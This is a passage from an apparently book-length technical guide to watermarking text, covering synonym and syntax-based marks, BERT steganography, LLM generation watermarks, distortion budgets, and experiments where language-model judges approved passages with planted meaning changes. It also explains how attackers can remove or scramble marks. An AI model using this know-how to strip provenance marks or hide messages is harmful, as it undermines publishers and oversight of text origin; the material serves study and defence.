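All these scores stand in for human judgement, so they can be tested against it. In 2023, Beauchemin and colleagues compared 22 scores used in text simplification with people's ratings of meaning. According to *JUDGEBERT*, many of the older scores correlated poorly with the ratings, and most of the ones built on modern language models correlated weakly.

People do not agree with one another very well either. In Baral's analysis of the insurance clauses, three of the five law students gave an average rating of 7.61 out of 10, while the other two gave 4.34. For 63 per cent of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. One student's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at only 0.60. The difference in length, a crude measure, did better, at 0.64. The students took off a point for each error, and the most common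 error was an omission, which makes a text shorter. When only single words are swapped, the difference in length is almost uninformative, as the 0.011 in the table shows. A score's high correlation with human ratings on one kind of text is therefore a poor reason to trust it on another kind.

A comparison in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on machine translation for 1,600 languages, was more favourable to automatic scores. They agreed rather well with human judgement overall and usually caught obvious inventions and translations that meant the opposite. They often went wrong when a single key word was mistranslated, because almost everything else in the sentence was correct. Such mistranslations are close to what a bad synonym does to a marked text. The scores were also poor at detecting a wrong level of formality and problems that ran across a paragraph.

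A language model judge does better in the table, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. Baral's judge gave sentences an average of 4.72 out of 10 when "may" replaced "must" and 8.02 when "must" replaced "may", though both edits change who is obliged to do what. The judge followed the students' marking scheme, which deducts one point per error, so a sentence with one disastrous error could still score nine. The judge's share of range rose to 0.687 with a plainer instruction, slightly above the entailment test's.

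Kaliutau found that language models missed a change in meaning more often when the text around it had been reworded. The experiment planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "all streams" for "some streams". One version of each passage kept the rest of the text as it was, and in another a model reworded everything except the planted sentence. Four language models then judged whether each version preserved the original meaning, and all four approved the reworded versions more often. Approvals rose from 12 of 73 to 60 of 77 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 1 of 78 to 27 of 78 for Qwen 3.8 27B, and from 34 of 76 to 61 of 77 for Gemma 4 31B, which had also produced the rewrites.

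One passage included the claim that people often mistake familiarity for understanding, and the planted edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected the edit on its own but approved the reworded passage that contained it, describing the change as a minor shift. This is a problem for anyone who marks a text by having a model rewrite all of it, because the judges were most lenient when the whole passage had been reworded.

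The judges did much better when Kaliutau gave them a short checklist, which told them to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, expression of possibility or frequency, scope and cause. Gemma still approved 19 of 80 bad passages, but the other three judges approved at most one each. The experiment did not show how often the checklist makes judges reject correct rewrites, because it included no full rewrites known to be correct. It would have been hard to find enough of them, since 20 of the 24 rewrites Kaliutau reviewed showed a possible shift in meaning beyond the planted one.

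For the market report, a sensible order would be to lock the protected words, check the rest with an entailment test and a judge with a checklist, and have a person review anything either one flags. A person should also read some of the versions that passed. Fernandez and colleagues used program code because it allows a firmer test, which is to run the marked program and see whether it still works.

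### A marked page of Dickens

Fernandez and colleagues used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to rewrite and mark a passage from *A Christmas Carol* in which Scrooge tells a ghost that it may be the result of something he ate. The two versions have an SBERT similarity of 0.904. The p-value is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 59,000. The rewrite has a low perplexity of 2.61 and is 7 per cent longer than the original. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that it keeps the original's tone, structure and factual content.

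The mark is certainly strong. But the versions differ in more than wording.

| Dickens | Marked version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "What evidence would you have of my reality" | "What evidence do you have to confirm my reality" | The ghost no longer asks what would convince Scrooge, only what he has |
| A disordered stomach "makes them cheats" | A digestive irregularity "can cause them to be misled" | Scrooge's senses used to deceive him and are now deceived themselves |
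| "a crumb of cheese" | | The cheese is gone |
| "more of gravy than of grave about you" | "more of gristle than of flesh about you" | The pun is gone |
| Scrooge did not feel "by any means waggish then" | He did not feel "particularly witty at any point" | A mood of the moment has become permanent |
| Silence "would play, Scrooge felt, the very deuce with him" | It "would play, Scrooge felt, a cruel and unforgiving reminder of the truth" | The new ending makes a different claim and is not good English |

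The pun is the worst loss. Scrooge means that the ghost comes from his dinner and not from a tomb, and the pun works because "gravy" and "grave" sound almost alike. The marked sentence uses "gristle" and "flesh", which are both parts of a piece of meat, so it loses both the joke and the argument. The next paragraph still contains the remark that Scrooge was not in the habit of making jokes, though he has now hardly made one. The cause of his fear also changes, from the ghost's voice, which in Dickens "disturbed the very marrow in his bones", to the spectre's unsettling presence.

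Whether this is acceptable again depends on genre. A student who wants to know what happens in the scene would learn roughly the right things, but a publisher of Dickens could not sell this version. An editor with a list of protected features for fiction, including wordplay, images and the narrator's voice, would have rejected the passage at once. An editor using a list drawn up for encyclopedia articles might have caught the change to the cheese but missed the loss of the pun.

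The passage is only one example, from a small model, and Fernandez and colleagues found that larger models preserve meaning better but tend to leave weaker marks. They also acknowledge that automatic scores cannot measure everything human readers notice. Still, they chose the example to illustrate good quality, and it scored above 0.9 for similarity despite all the changes in the table.

### One limit for the marker and another for the attacker

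Someone planning a mark must decide whether each change is acceptable and also set a number for how much the whole text can change. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2000) describes information hiding as a game between the hider and an attacker. The journal article of the same title (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) includes limits on distortion and calculates how much information can get through. In some cases, including the one in which only small distortions are possible, blind detection (reading the mark without the cover text) does not in principle reduce that amount.

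In *The Hiding Virtues of Ambiguity*, Topkara and colleagues apply this model to text. Take a cover text s with N words, a marked text x and a function d₁ that gives the damage done by changing one word into another. The damage to the whole text is the average over its words:

d₁(s, x) = (1/N) × (d₁(s₁, x₁) + d₁(s₂, x₂) + … + d₁(s_N, x_N)).

Let k be the key, m the payload, |M| the number of possible payloads and f(s, m, k) the marked text that results from them. The probability of a given cover text and key is p(s, k). The marker must then keep

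Σ p(s, k) × (1/|M|) × d₁(s, f(s, m, k)) ≤ D₁,

where the sum runs over all cover texts, keys and payloads. The attacker receives x and turns it into y with probability A(y | x). A second function, d₂, measures the damage this does to the text's value for the attacker, who must keep

Σ p(x) × A(y | x) × d₂(x, y) ≤ D₂.

D₁ is the most damage the marker may do, and D₂ is the most the attacker can do before the stolen text stops being worth stealing. The functions that measure the two kinds of damage can differ, because a pirate site may accept a version that the publisher would not sell.

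Both limits are averages, so they are weaker than they look. A marking program can stay within D₁ over a thousand texts and still ruin one of them. In a thousand-word text, changing "may" to "must" adds only a thousandth of that change's distortion to the average. If the distortion function scores every swap equally, the change counts no more than replacing "roughly" with "about". D₁ is useful for limiting distortion in the rest of the text, but only after the editor has ruled out changes to the protected words.

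A language model that marks its own text has no cover text to damage. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to limit how much the mark may change the model's output instead. The first uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference between two distributions that Cachin applied to secrecy. At each token, the model's marked probabilities may differ from its ordinary ones by at most Δ. The number of tokens needed to detect the mark is then proportional to 1/Δ, so halving Δ doubles it. Finding out which of N users produced the text takes at least on the order of log N / Δ tokens. The second limit allows a strong mark on each marked token but fixes the maximum number of tokens that can be marked. A proofreader could check a few strongly marked places one by one, but not a slight shift in every word.

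### Making removal expensive

Among several harmless changes, the marker would like the one that is hardest to undo. *Words Are Not Enough* ranks them by a ratio,

gain = E[δ₂] / δ₁,

where δ₁ is the damage done by the marker's change and E[δ₂] the damage an attacker can expect to do by altering the result without knowing the original. A gain of 5 means that each unit of damage the marker does costs the attacker five.

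Replacing an ambiguous word with a synonym can greatly change a sentence's meaning. For example, "survive" and "die" are both synonyms of some sense of "go", so an attacker who swaps words automatically may change the marked sentence "he went without water and food for 3 days" into one in which he survived without them or died without them.

Topkara and colleagues measure this by averaging the distance between the original word's sense and every sense of the new word. Suppose the verb in the cover text is "impact", and the right sense of a substitute is at distance 1 and every other sense at distance 6. (The distances are invented, but the numbers of senses come from the dictionary they used.) "Affect" has 5 senses, so its average is (1 + 4 × 6)/5 = 5. "Touch" has 15, so its average is (1 + 14 × 6)/15 ≈ 5.7. The marker should choose "touch" because its average is higher.

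Readers may well find "affect" clearer. The ratio doesn't reflect this, because every synonym in the tests had a δ₁ of 1, however vague it was. In one of the paper's examples, "The gas station is after the cant on highway 52" becomes "the gas station is after the bank on highway 52". A cant is a slope in the turn of a road, and so is one kind of bank. But Topkara and colleagues point out that it is no longer obvious whether the sentence refers to a slope, a riverbank or a financial institution. This ambiguity hinders an attacker's software, but it also makes the sentence harder for people to understand. The defence is also weaker now, because it relied on programs being bad at telling word senses apart, and current language models are much better at this than the software of 2006.

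Both papers from 2006 also recommend using all of D₁. The marker should keep changing words after the mark is complete, until the text reaches the limit. The attacker does not know which words the marker changed, and so cannot simply restore them. If the text is already at the limit, any further round of blind changes will damage it too much for it to be worth having.

This argument measures damage from the cover text, but the formula for D₂ measures it from the marked text. If the attacker's readers will accept a given amount of damage on top of the marker's, the extra changes don't protect the mark. They help only if the marker's damage and the attacker's count toward the same limit, as they might with a technical manual that becomes useless after a certain number of errors. An attacker who can reword the text without lowering its quality faces no limit in either case, and proofs that strong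 marks can be removed start from that possibility.

If one subscriber in a thousand leaks the report, the other 999 also get a worse text so that the thief has less room to alter it. D₁ is defined as damage that readers will tolerate, but by the measures used to set it, the Dickens rewrite was acceptable and "affect" and "touch" were equally good. Because the limit is so uncertain, it is safer to stay well below it.

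### Budgeting a mark in a text with 200 replaceable words

Suppose a report has 200 words with one acceptable substitute each, and the editor may change 30 of them. The key assigns 0 to one word of each pair and 1 to the other. To store a bit, the editor keeps the word if it already has the right value and swaps it if it doesn't. About half the words will already have the right value, so 30 changes are enough to store about 60 bits.

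The editor could use them for 60 different bits or for five copies of 12 bits, which is enough to tell 4,096 recipients apart. With five copies, whoever reads the mark takes a majority vote on each bit and gets it wrong only if at least three of its copies have flipped.

Now an attacker picks 30 of the 200 words at random and resets each by tossing a coin between the two alternatives. A given word has a 15 per cent chance of being picked, and half the resets leave it as it was, so 7.5 per cent of the copies flip. With p for that share, the chance of losing a bit is

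10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.0038.

The probability that all 12 bits survive is (1 − 0.0038)¹², or about 96 per cent. With 60 bits stored once each, every place has to survive, and the probability of that is 0.925⁶⁰, or about 1 per cent.

| Payload | Attack | Copies that flip | Whole payload survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits, five copies each | 30 words reset | 7.5% | 96% |
| 60 bits, one copy each | 30 words reset | 7.5% | 1% |
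| 12 bits, five copies each | 30 words swapped | 15% | 72% |
| 12 bits, five copies each | 120 words reset | 30% | 12% |

The third row is the fairest match. Thirty resets change only about 15 words, while 30 outright swaps change as many words as the editor did, so D₁ and D₂ are both 30/200 = 0.15. In the last row, the attacker can make about 60 real changes, twice the editor's allowance.

The calculation assumes that the copies flip independently of one another. An attacker who rewrites a whole paragraph breaks this assumption, and if all five copies of a bit are in that paragraph, the bit is probably lost. The editor should therefore use the key to scatter the copies through the text. The key has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew where the copies were could destroy a bit with three swaps. The calculation also assumes that exactly half the words are already right. In practice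 the number varies, and 60 places need more than the limit of 30 changes in about 45 per cent of texts. Ten bits in five copies need only 50 places, are still enough for a thousand subscribers, and exceed the limit in about 6 per cent of texts.

In the same report, the editor gains by using the full allowance of changes. Suppose the report becomes worthless to everyone once 55 of its 200 words differ from the cover text. A payload of 4 bits in five copies needs about 10 changes. If the editor stops there, the attacker can make about 50 random swaps before reaching 55, and the payload survives 65 per cent of the time. If the editor adds 20 changes that carry no information, the attacker can make only about 36 swaps, and the chance of survival rises to 84 per cent. If the editor instead uses those 20 changes for more copies of the payload, each bit has 15 copies rather than five. The attacker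 can still make only about 36 swaps, but the payload now survives about 99 per cent of the time. Changes that carry no information are therefore worth considering, if at all, only once there is no room for another copy.

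## Marking a finished text by swapping words and rearranging sentences

The editor of the market report found ten pairs of wordings by hand. A publisher that wants to mark every article it sells needs software to find them, and software makes mistakes an editor rarely makes. It may swap in a word that doesn't fit, or later misread its own mark because a word can have several meanings.

### T-Lex and words with several meanings

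Keith Winstein's T-Lex was one of the first working programs for hiding bits in synonyms. It takes the synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words into sets, one for each meaning. T-Lex numbers the words in a set alphabetically, and the payload determines which numbered word it uses, as in the sentence about Midshire.

This goes wrong when a word belongs to more than one set, as "go" does. In alphabetical order, "go" is number 1 in the set with "blend" and number 0 in the set with "lead". Reading the bit therefore requires working out which sense of "go" the text uses, and the software of the time could not do that reliably.

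T-Lex avoids the problem by treating words as interchangeable only if they belong to exactly the same sets, as Topkara and colleagues explain. If one set contains A and B, and another contains A, B and C, T-Lex keeps A and B and discards C. This makes the mark safe to read, but it excludes most common words, because they tend to have several unrelated meanings. The remaining words are often odd, which is why T-Lex replaces "nothing" with "nada".

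Topkara shows what T-Lex did when it hid a short message in *Pride and Prejudice*.

| Austen | T-Lex |
|---|---|
| "making new acquaintances every day" | "fashioning new acquaintances every day" |
| "soon afterwards dispatched" | "soon subsequently dispatched" |
| "say nothing of the bad" | "say nada of the bad" |
| "likes your sister undoubtedly" | "likes your sister doubtless" |

"Nada" is wrong for Austen, though it might pass in a text message. "Subsequently" is a good substitute for "afterwards" and fails here only because it follows "soon". Even a carefully made list of synonyms can't prevent that kind of error, because the fault lies in the combination of words. Odd words also reveal that a text contains hidden information. A detector trained on ordinary and altered sentences recognised 84.9 per cent of the sentences that T-Lex had altered.

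### How Equimark reads a word without knowing its sense

Equimark, the program that Topkara and colleagues built in 2006, gives each word a single value that holds for all its senses. The reader then doesn't need to know which sense is meant, so the program doesn't need to avoid ambiguous words and is designed to favor them.

1. The program builds a graph from WordNet. Each point is a word in one of its senses, lines connect synonyms, and each line has a number for how different the two ends are. Extra lines connect the senses of the same word.
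2. The key selects part of the graph and colours the words in it. Blue stands for 1, green for 0 and black for no value. The program tries to give synonyms opposite colours, so that a word with the wrong value has a substitute with the right one.
3. To embed the payload, the program goes through the cover text. When it reaches a coloured word, it makes sure that the word there has the colour of the next bit, and swaps in a synonym if necessary. If several synonyms have the right colour, it takes the one whose senses are on average furthest from the original meaning. After the last bit it starts again with the first, so a long text holds several copies.
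4. To read the mark, the program looks up each word, writes down 1 for blue and 0 for green, and skips black words.

The colouring can run into contradictions. If "lead" is already blue and "blend" is green, "go" would need the opposite colour from both, which is impossible, so it becomes black. Words with only one sense are also black, because they don't confuse an attacker.

"Jury" is a less obvious case. The jury in a competition can also be called a "panel", but WordNet has no synonym for the jury in a court. If "jury" were blue and the next bit were 0, the program could not replace the word in a sentence about a murder trial, and the reader would find a wrong bit. Equimark therefore colours a word black if any of its senses lacks a synonym, unless that sense is very rare. In one sample colouring, 12,116 entries were blue, 11,993 green and 172,289 black, so about one entry in eight could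 carry a bit.

Reading the mark takes so little computing that Topkara and colleagues imagined web crawlers checking for marks as they index pages. But the scheme is fragile because the decoder takes the bits in order. Deleting one coloured word moves every later bit up a place, and replacing a black word with a coloured one moves them down a place. WordNet is public, so an attacker can work out some of the black words and swap them at random to cause such shifts. Topkara and colleagues mention this attack without measuring it and suggest an error-correcting code, though the usual codes of that kind repair wrong bits better than missing ones.

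Topkara and colleagues tested the program on a file of 1,815 tagged tokens from a collection in which people had labelled each word with its sense by hand. The program had to embed 10 random bits with at most 15 substitutions, and it found many ways to do so. The formula for the attacker's damage predicts that undoing the mark would do roughly 215 to 245 units of damage, where each of the marker's own swaps counts as one unit. Nobody tested this prediction by attacking the text. The hand labels also meant the program did not have to work out what a word means before replacing it, which is the hardest part of its job. The small payload is little evidence of capacity, since the researchers chose 10 bits to keep their graph readable.

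### Ambiguity as a defence in 2026

Equimark's preference for vague words was reasonable when programs were bad at telling word senses apart, but they no longer are. An attacker's program only has to find another word that fits the sentence, which language models learn to do, and it can do this without identifying the original word's sense.

"Touch" scored higher than "affect" as a substitute for "impact" only because the formula assumes that the attacker picks a sense at random. Keep the invented distances of 1 for the right sense and 6 for every other, but suppose that the attacker finds the right sense nine times out of ten. The expected damage is

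0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5

for both words. "Touch" has lost its advantage, and the reader is still left with the vaguer word.

The rest of Equimark doesn't depend on the premise. An attacker with a good language model still doesn't know the colours, so they have to destroy the mark by changing many words that may not carry it. Better software also helps the marker, who can now use a model to label the word senses. Someone building Equimark today should keep the keyed colouring and choose the clearest synonym of the right colour.

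### Checking a word against its context

The program could easily avoid phrases like "soon subsequently" by checking the neighbouring words. Chang and Clark (2010) did this in *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution and Vertex Colour Coding*, using Google's large collection of counts of short word sequences on the web. Their program rejects a synonym if it hardly ever occurs with the words around it.

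They also let ambiguous words back in. Their method links synonyms in a graph and gives linked words different codes. "Go" is a synonym of both "lead" and "blend", but those two are not synonyms of each other. Both can therefore have the code 0, while "go" gets 1, and a reader who finds "go" writes down 1 whichever meaning it has. Equimark has only two values and leaves out the words that don't fit. With more codes, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11, fewer words are left out and one word can carry two bits. The longer version, *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution and a Novel Vertex Coding Method* (Chang and Clark, 2014), is also steganography, so it was meant to keep a message secret rather than to survive editing.

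*Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (Ueoka, Murawaki and Kurohashi, 2021) cites that work for a capacity of 2 bits per sentence, and replaces both the dictionary and the checks with BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words from the text on either side. The sender blanks out every third token, skipping punctuation, numbers, very common words such as "the", and the later parts of split words. For each gap, BERT gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sender keeps those above 2 per cent. If five tokens pass, the sender gives four of them the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and fills the gap with the one whose code matches the next two bits of the payload. The receiver blanks out the same places, runs the same model and gets the same lists.

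The edited texts held 0.204 bits per word, or about 4 bits in a twenty-word sentence. A comparison program that wrote new text with the language model GPT-2 held 1.67 bits per word, but its texts were easier to detect. A detector trained on examples told them from real texts with 81.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent for the edited texts and 50 per cent for guessing. Human readers rated the edited texts 4.32 out of 5 for naturalness and correctness, slightly below the GPT-2 texts at 4.43 and real texts at 4.54.

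None of these scores measures whether the text still means the same. BERT proposes words that fit, and "Basel" fits wherever "Geneva" does. In one example, a sentence about Switzerland's "amazing" scientific community and Geneva University became one about its "international" community and Basel University. Readers gave it a perfect 5.0. For a message in disguise this is a success, but a publisher would have to print a correction. (A less lucky sentence got "negative negative feedback" and a rating of 2.8.)

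To leave names unchanged, Ueoka and colleagues suggest skipping every capitalised word, because both sides can apply that rule without error. If they used software to find the names instead, the receiver's software might recognise different names in the changed text and then blank out the wrong places. Splitting words into smaller tokens can also cause a mismatch. For 1.41 per cent of the blanked-out tokens, at least one candidate replacement would have made the receiver's software divide the text differently from the sender's.

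A single edit can cause the same confusion. Adding a word early in a sentence shifts the count for the rest of it, and changing a word alters the lists that BERT produces for nearby gaps. A watermark based on this method would need places that an editor is unlikely to change.

### Choosing places that survive small edits

Yoo, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-bit Natural Language Watermarking through Invariant Features*, look for such places by identifying the parts of a sentence that a pirate has to keep. A film review that no longer names the film is worth little, so names and other keywords make good anchors. One version of their method blanks out the word next to a keyword, but never the keyword itself. Another blanks out words with particular grammatical roles, such as prepositions, in a fixed order of preference.

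To test the anchors, the researchers deleted, inserted or replaced 5 per cent of the words in film reviews. Depending on the type of edit, the reader found the same places in 94 to 97 per cent of cases with keywords and 92 to 96 per cent with grammar. For ContextLS, a 2022 method without such anchors, the figure was 61 to 66 per cent.

The method must find the right place, and BERT must suggest the same words there. With the grammar-based version, both conditions held in only 52 to 61 per cent of cases. Yoo and colleagues therefore trained BERT further to give the same suggestions for intact and damaged versions of a sentence. This raised the share by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the texts.

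The full method reads every bit correctly from an unedited text. The table gives its capacity and the share of bits it misreads after editing, from the mildest of the three types of edit to the worst.

| Text | Bits per word | Wrong bits, 2.5% of words edited | Wrong bits, 5% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.144 | 7–11% | 16–20% |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.136 | 14–21% | 20–28% |
| *Dracula* | 0.146 | 3–8% | 16–18% |
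| *Wuthering Heights* | 0.114 | 6–10% | 13–17% |

On the film reviews, ContextLS got 22 to 30 per cent of the bits wrong at the lower level of editing and 34 to 39 per cent at the higher one, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

The market report needs ten correct bits. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35 per cent of the time. With five copies and a majority vote on each bit, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. At an error rate of 20 per cent, five copies give only a 55 per cent chance. These probabilities again assume independent errors. The five copies take 50 bits, or about 350 words at the capacity measured on film reviews, so they fit in a report of several pages.

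These attacks were mild. In a sentence of twenty words, 5 per cent is one word, and at 2.5 per cent the rounding rule leaves any shorter sentence unchanged. Yoo and colleagues also discarded edited texts whose sentence embeddings had a similarity to the original below 0.98. They did not test paraphrasing, which they acknowledge could change the grammar that the positions depend on. A language model can now reword a whole text with little effort, so the table is best read as a historical record of how word marks from the time of BERT held up against someone who changes a few words.

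Yoo and colleagues measured fidelity with an entailment score and the similarity of sentence embeddings. Their marked texts had entailment scores of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for ContextLS and 0.84 to 0.89 for the synonym method of Topkara and colleagues. Five people rated 20 samples and gave the new method 3.90 for preserved meaning and ContextLS 4.22. They found hardly any difference in fluency.

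The examples show larger changes in meaning than the scores suggest. Because the method avoids changing keywords, it often changes small words that determine the logic of a sentence. In a film review that calls science fiction "underfunded, underappreciated and misunderstood", it replaced "and" with "nor", yet the entailment score was 0.996. Yoo and colleagues noticed the problem with conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and found that excluding them from replacement made little difference to capacity or robustness. But in a sample marked under that stricter rule, "unless" became "if" in a *Wuthering Heights* character's warning that someone would be "your death unless you overreach him", which reversed its meaning.

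The protected list should therefore also include connecting words such as "unless" and "before". Protecting them rules out many of the places where a mark would best survive editing, because words that an attacker cannot safely change are often unsafe for the marker to change too.

### Using one sentence to point to the next

The Purdue group's 2001 scheme leaves the words mostly unchanged and stores bits in the grammar. "I took the book" and "The book was taken by me" contain nearly the same words, but their parse trees, which show how words combine into phrases and phrases into a sentence, are different.

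Topkara describes how the scheme turns a tree into bits. The scheme numbers the points of the tree from the top down and adds a secret number to each point's number. A point gets a 1 if the sum is a quadratic residue, which is a remainder left when a square is divided by a secret prime, and a 0 if it isn't. In a small example, the prime is 11, so squares leave the remainders 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and the secret number is 2. A real prime would be far larger. A simplified tree for the active sentence has five points.

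| Point of the tree | Number | Number + 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| "I" | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Verb phrase | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| "took" | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| "the book" | 5 | 7 | 0 |

The scheme then reads the labels from the bottom up, taking each phrase after its parts. The order is "I", "took", "the book", the verb phrase and the whole sentence, which gives 10011. The passive sentence gives 1001011 in the same way, if its tree has seven points. An attacker without the prime can see that the structure has changed but can't tell which bits have changed.

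The reader still has to know which sentences carry the payload. The scheme scrambles each sentence's string with the key to get a rank. The sentence with the lowest rank is a marker, and the one after it in the text is the carrier. The program rearranges the carrier until its string holds the next part of the payload, then uses the sentence with the second-lowest rank as the next marker.

The marker cannot also be the carrier, because rearranging it would change its rank. But using the next sentence as the carrier makes the mark depend on the order of the text. If an editor moves the marker to another paragraph or inserts a sentence after it, the reader will check the wrong sentence for the mark. A change elsewhere can also lower the rank of an unrelated sentence enough to make it a false marker.

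Topkara and colleagues estimate the chance that a random change to one sentence damages a payload bit at about |M|/n, where |M| is the number of bits in the payload and n is the number of sentences. For a ten-bit payload, the risk per change is about 1 per cent in a text of 1,000 sentences and about 20 per cent in a report of 50. The scheme therefore suits short payloads in long manuals and directives.

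*Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing* (Atallah, 2002) presents a version for texts as short as news agency reports. It uses trees that represent a sentence's meaning instead of its grammar, and it halves the number of sentences the mark affects. The program can also make a sentence more or less detailed. If a report's second paragraph says that a bank has its head office in Leeds, for example, the program could add or remove "Leeds-based" in the fifth. This slightly changes the content of that sentence but not of the report as a whole.

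According to Topkara, this version held around 8 bits in a typical marked sentence, though nobody measured how many sentences it could mark. It also required software that could work out what any sentence meant and who or what "she" or "the company" referred to. Such software did not exist outside narrow subjects. This version kept the rule that one sentence points to the next, so reordering the sentences breaks it in the same way.

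To detect tampering, *Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing* combines the two versions into a fragile mark. Any real change to a text of n sentences breaks the mark with probability 1 − 2^(−b(n+1)), where b is a small whole number that depends on how often the text refers back to the same things. With b = 1 and nine sentences, about one change in a thousand goes undetected.

### Separate features for selecting and embedding

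Enigmark, which Topkara and colleagues published in 2006, uses one feature of a sentence to decide whether it carries a bit and an unrelated feature to hold the bit. The first might be the presence of a word from a secret list, and the second might be the passive voice or the number of prepositions. Rearranging a sentence keeps its words, so the sentence stays selected and the scheme no longer needs a separate sentence to point to it.

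For each position in the payload, the key picks one pair of features to stand for 0 and another to stand for 1. Suppose the third bit is a 1, and its pair is "contains a listed word" and "has at least two prepositions". The text has 40 sentences with a listed word, and normally a quarter of such sentences would have two prepositions, which makes 10. The program rewrites ten others so that there are 20. A chi-squared test compares the counts with what ordinary text would have:

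χ² = (20 − 10)²/10 + (20 − 30)²/30 ≈ 13.3.

A value this large occurs by chance in about one text in 3,800. The reader computes the same figure for the pair that stands for 0, finds nothing unusual, and writes down 1. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the counts. If an editor undoes three of the ten rewrites, the value falls to 6.5, which still occurs by chance in only about one text in a hundred.

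In this example, embedding a single bit takes ten rewritten sentences. One rewrite can help embed several bits at once, since the groups of sentences that carry them may overlap, but Topkara concedes that the method needs a rather long text. The two features must also be unrelated in the text being marked. Freud was fond of double negatives, so in a book that quotes him a lot, sentences with psychological terms would have an excess of double negatives before anyone embedded a mark.

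The 2006 prototype could only turn active sentences into passive ones and back. It used one program to parse a sentence and another to write the new version. Topkara and colleagues used 1,804 sentences from Reuters news stories that the parser had been able to analyse.

| Change | Sentences it applied to | Grammatical results |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 54 | 20 |
| Passive to active | 26 | 11 |

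The method succeeded on one in every 58 sentences, and the 31 successes include the sentence in which October holds presidential elections. At one bit per success, ten bits would take about 580 sentences of news. Topkara and colleagues rightly warn that testing two transformations with narrow rules doesn't show how well the method could work with more transformations.

The software damaged the text even without adding a mark. When it only took sentences apart and wrote them out again, the result had a BLEU score of 0.47, which reflects the effect of this rewriting and not of marking. The best program in a 2005 test of Arabic-to-English translation scored 0.51. The comparison is loose, because the score rises with the number of reference translations, but it gives an idea of how badly the software of the time copied English into English.

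A current language model can put nearly any suitable sentence into the passive, so the low success rates are out of date. But an attacker can use the same model to turn the sentences back. Topkara and colleagues argued that undoing every possible change would take a lot of work and spoil the style, and that the attacker doesn't know which features carry the mark. Language models have removed only the first of these obstacles, the work. Putting a whole editorial into the active voice still changes how it reads, and may leave other features that carry the mark, such as prepositions, untouched. However, a pirate who only wants the facts in a news story won't mind the change in style.

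### Choosing the changes and having the author approve them

Swapping words tends to make a text less precise, and rearranging sentences tends to weaken its style, so a contract is usually better marked by rearranging and a short story by swapping words. In a contract, "vendor" and "seller" may have separate definitions, while the order of two addresses usually doesn't matter. In a story, the author may have moved a phrase to the end of a sentence for effect but not mind whether "start" becomes "begin".

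Capacity seldom determines whether to swap words or rearrange sentences. In WordNet, "go" has 17 synonyms in one of its senses, enough for 4 bits, while "lie" has at most 4 in any one sense, enough for 2. The number of possible rearrangements varies just as much between sentences. Topkara gives the example "he said canada and britain recently rejected the idea", which allows at least four independent changes, enough for 4 bits. The second half can become passive, "recently" can move, the countries can swap places, and "he said" can go to the end. "I run every morning" allows none of these changes. Most of these options disappear if the result must sound natural and keep the same meaning. One or two bits per sentence is a sensible planning figure for either method, though many sentences will hold none.

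Word swaps and rearrangements can also be combined. In another of Topkara's examples, "I bought milk and cereal" becomes "I purchased cereal and milk", which stores one bit in the choice of verb and one in the order of the nouns. A publisher could instead store the same bit in both places, so that a copy remains if someone replaces the verb.

Authors can help with all of this. They can usually say which of two sentences is better, which gives marking text an advantage over marking pictures, since a photographer cannot choose between two nearly identical pixels. Topkara suggests that the program let the author choose among several versions that carry the right bit. If none is acceptable, the author can rewrite the sentence. The author can also tell the program which sense of a word is meant, or supply substitutes that no dictionary lists. For example, "the sleuth" can replace the detective's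 name in a Sherlock Holmes story, but in an Agatha Christie novel it may mean Hercule Poirot or Miss Marple.

To approve all 1,024 versions of the market report, the author only has to read both wordings at each of the ten places, as long as each place is in a different sentence and the choices don't affect one another. If two places are in the same sentence, the author should read all four combinations, because "soon afterwards" and "subsequently" are each fine alone but repetitive together.

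The publisher can also keep the approved list. To read the mark in a leaked copy, it finds the ten sentences and checks which wording each one has. It doesn't need a graph of synonyms or BERT, and an extra word elsewhere in the report cannot shift the bits. Detection is no longer blind, because the publisher has to know which report it is looking at and keep the list for as long as the report might leak. That is easy for a publisher with a few valuable reports a week, but a service that searches the web for millions of marked articles would rather look up each word with a key.

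## Marking a language model's text as it is written

An editor who watermarks an existing text, such as a market report, can compare each changed sentence with the original. A chatbot's answer to a question about the weather has no original text to compare with, because it is marked as the model writes it. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson describes the original document, before the model draws its tokens, as only "a cloud of probabilities".

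When a language model's text is marked as it is written, there is no cover text to preserve, so fidelity needs a different definition. One statistical standard is that the marked model should give each possible answer as often as the unmarked model would. Another, more practical standard is that the answers should be as correct, readable and useful as before. A scheme can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, a small change in the probabilities may have no effect that readers would notice. A scheme that keeps the probabilities exactly right on average can still give every user the same poem.

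Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" a model gives "grey" a probability of 50 per cent, "overcast" 30 and "windy" 20. The main algorithms differ in what they do with these probabilities.

### The green-list scheme

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that makes some tokens more likely than the model alone would make them. The program takes five steps for each new token.

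1. It runs the model on the text so far and gets a score for every token, called a logit. Normally the model turns the logits l into probabilities by the rule p_v = e^(l_v) / Σ e^(l_u), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
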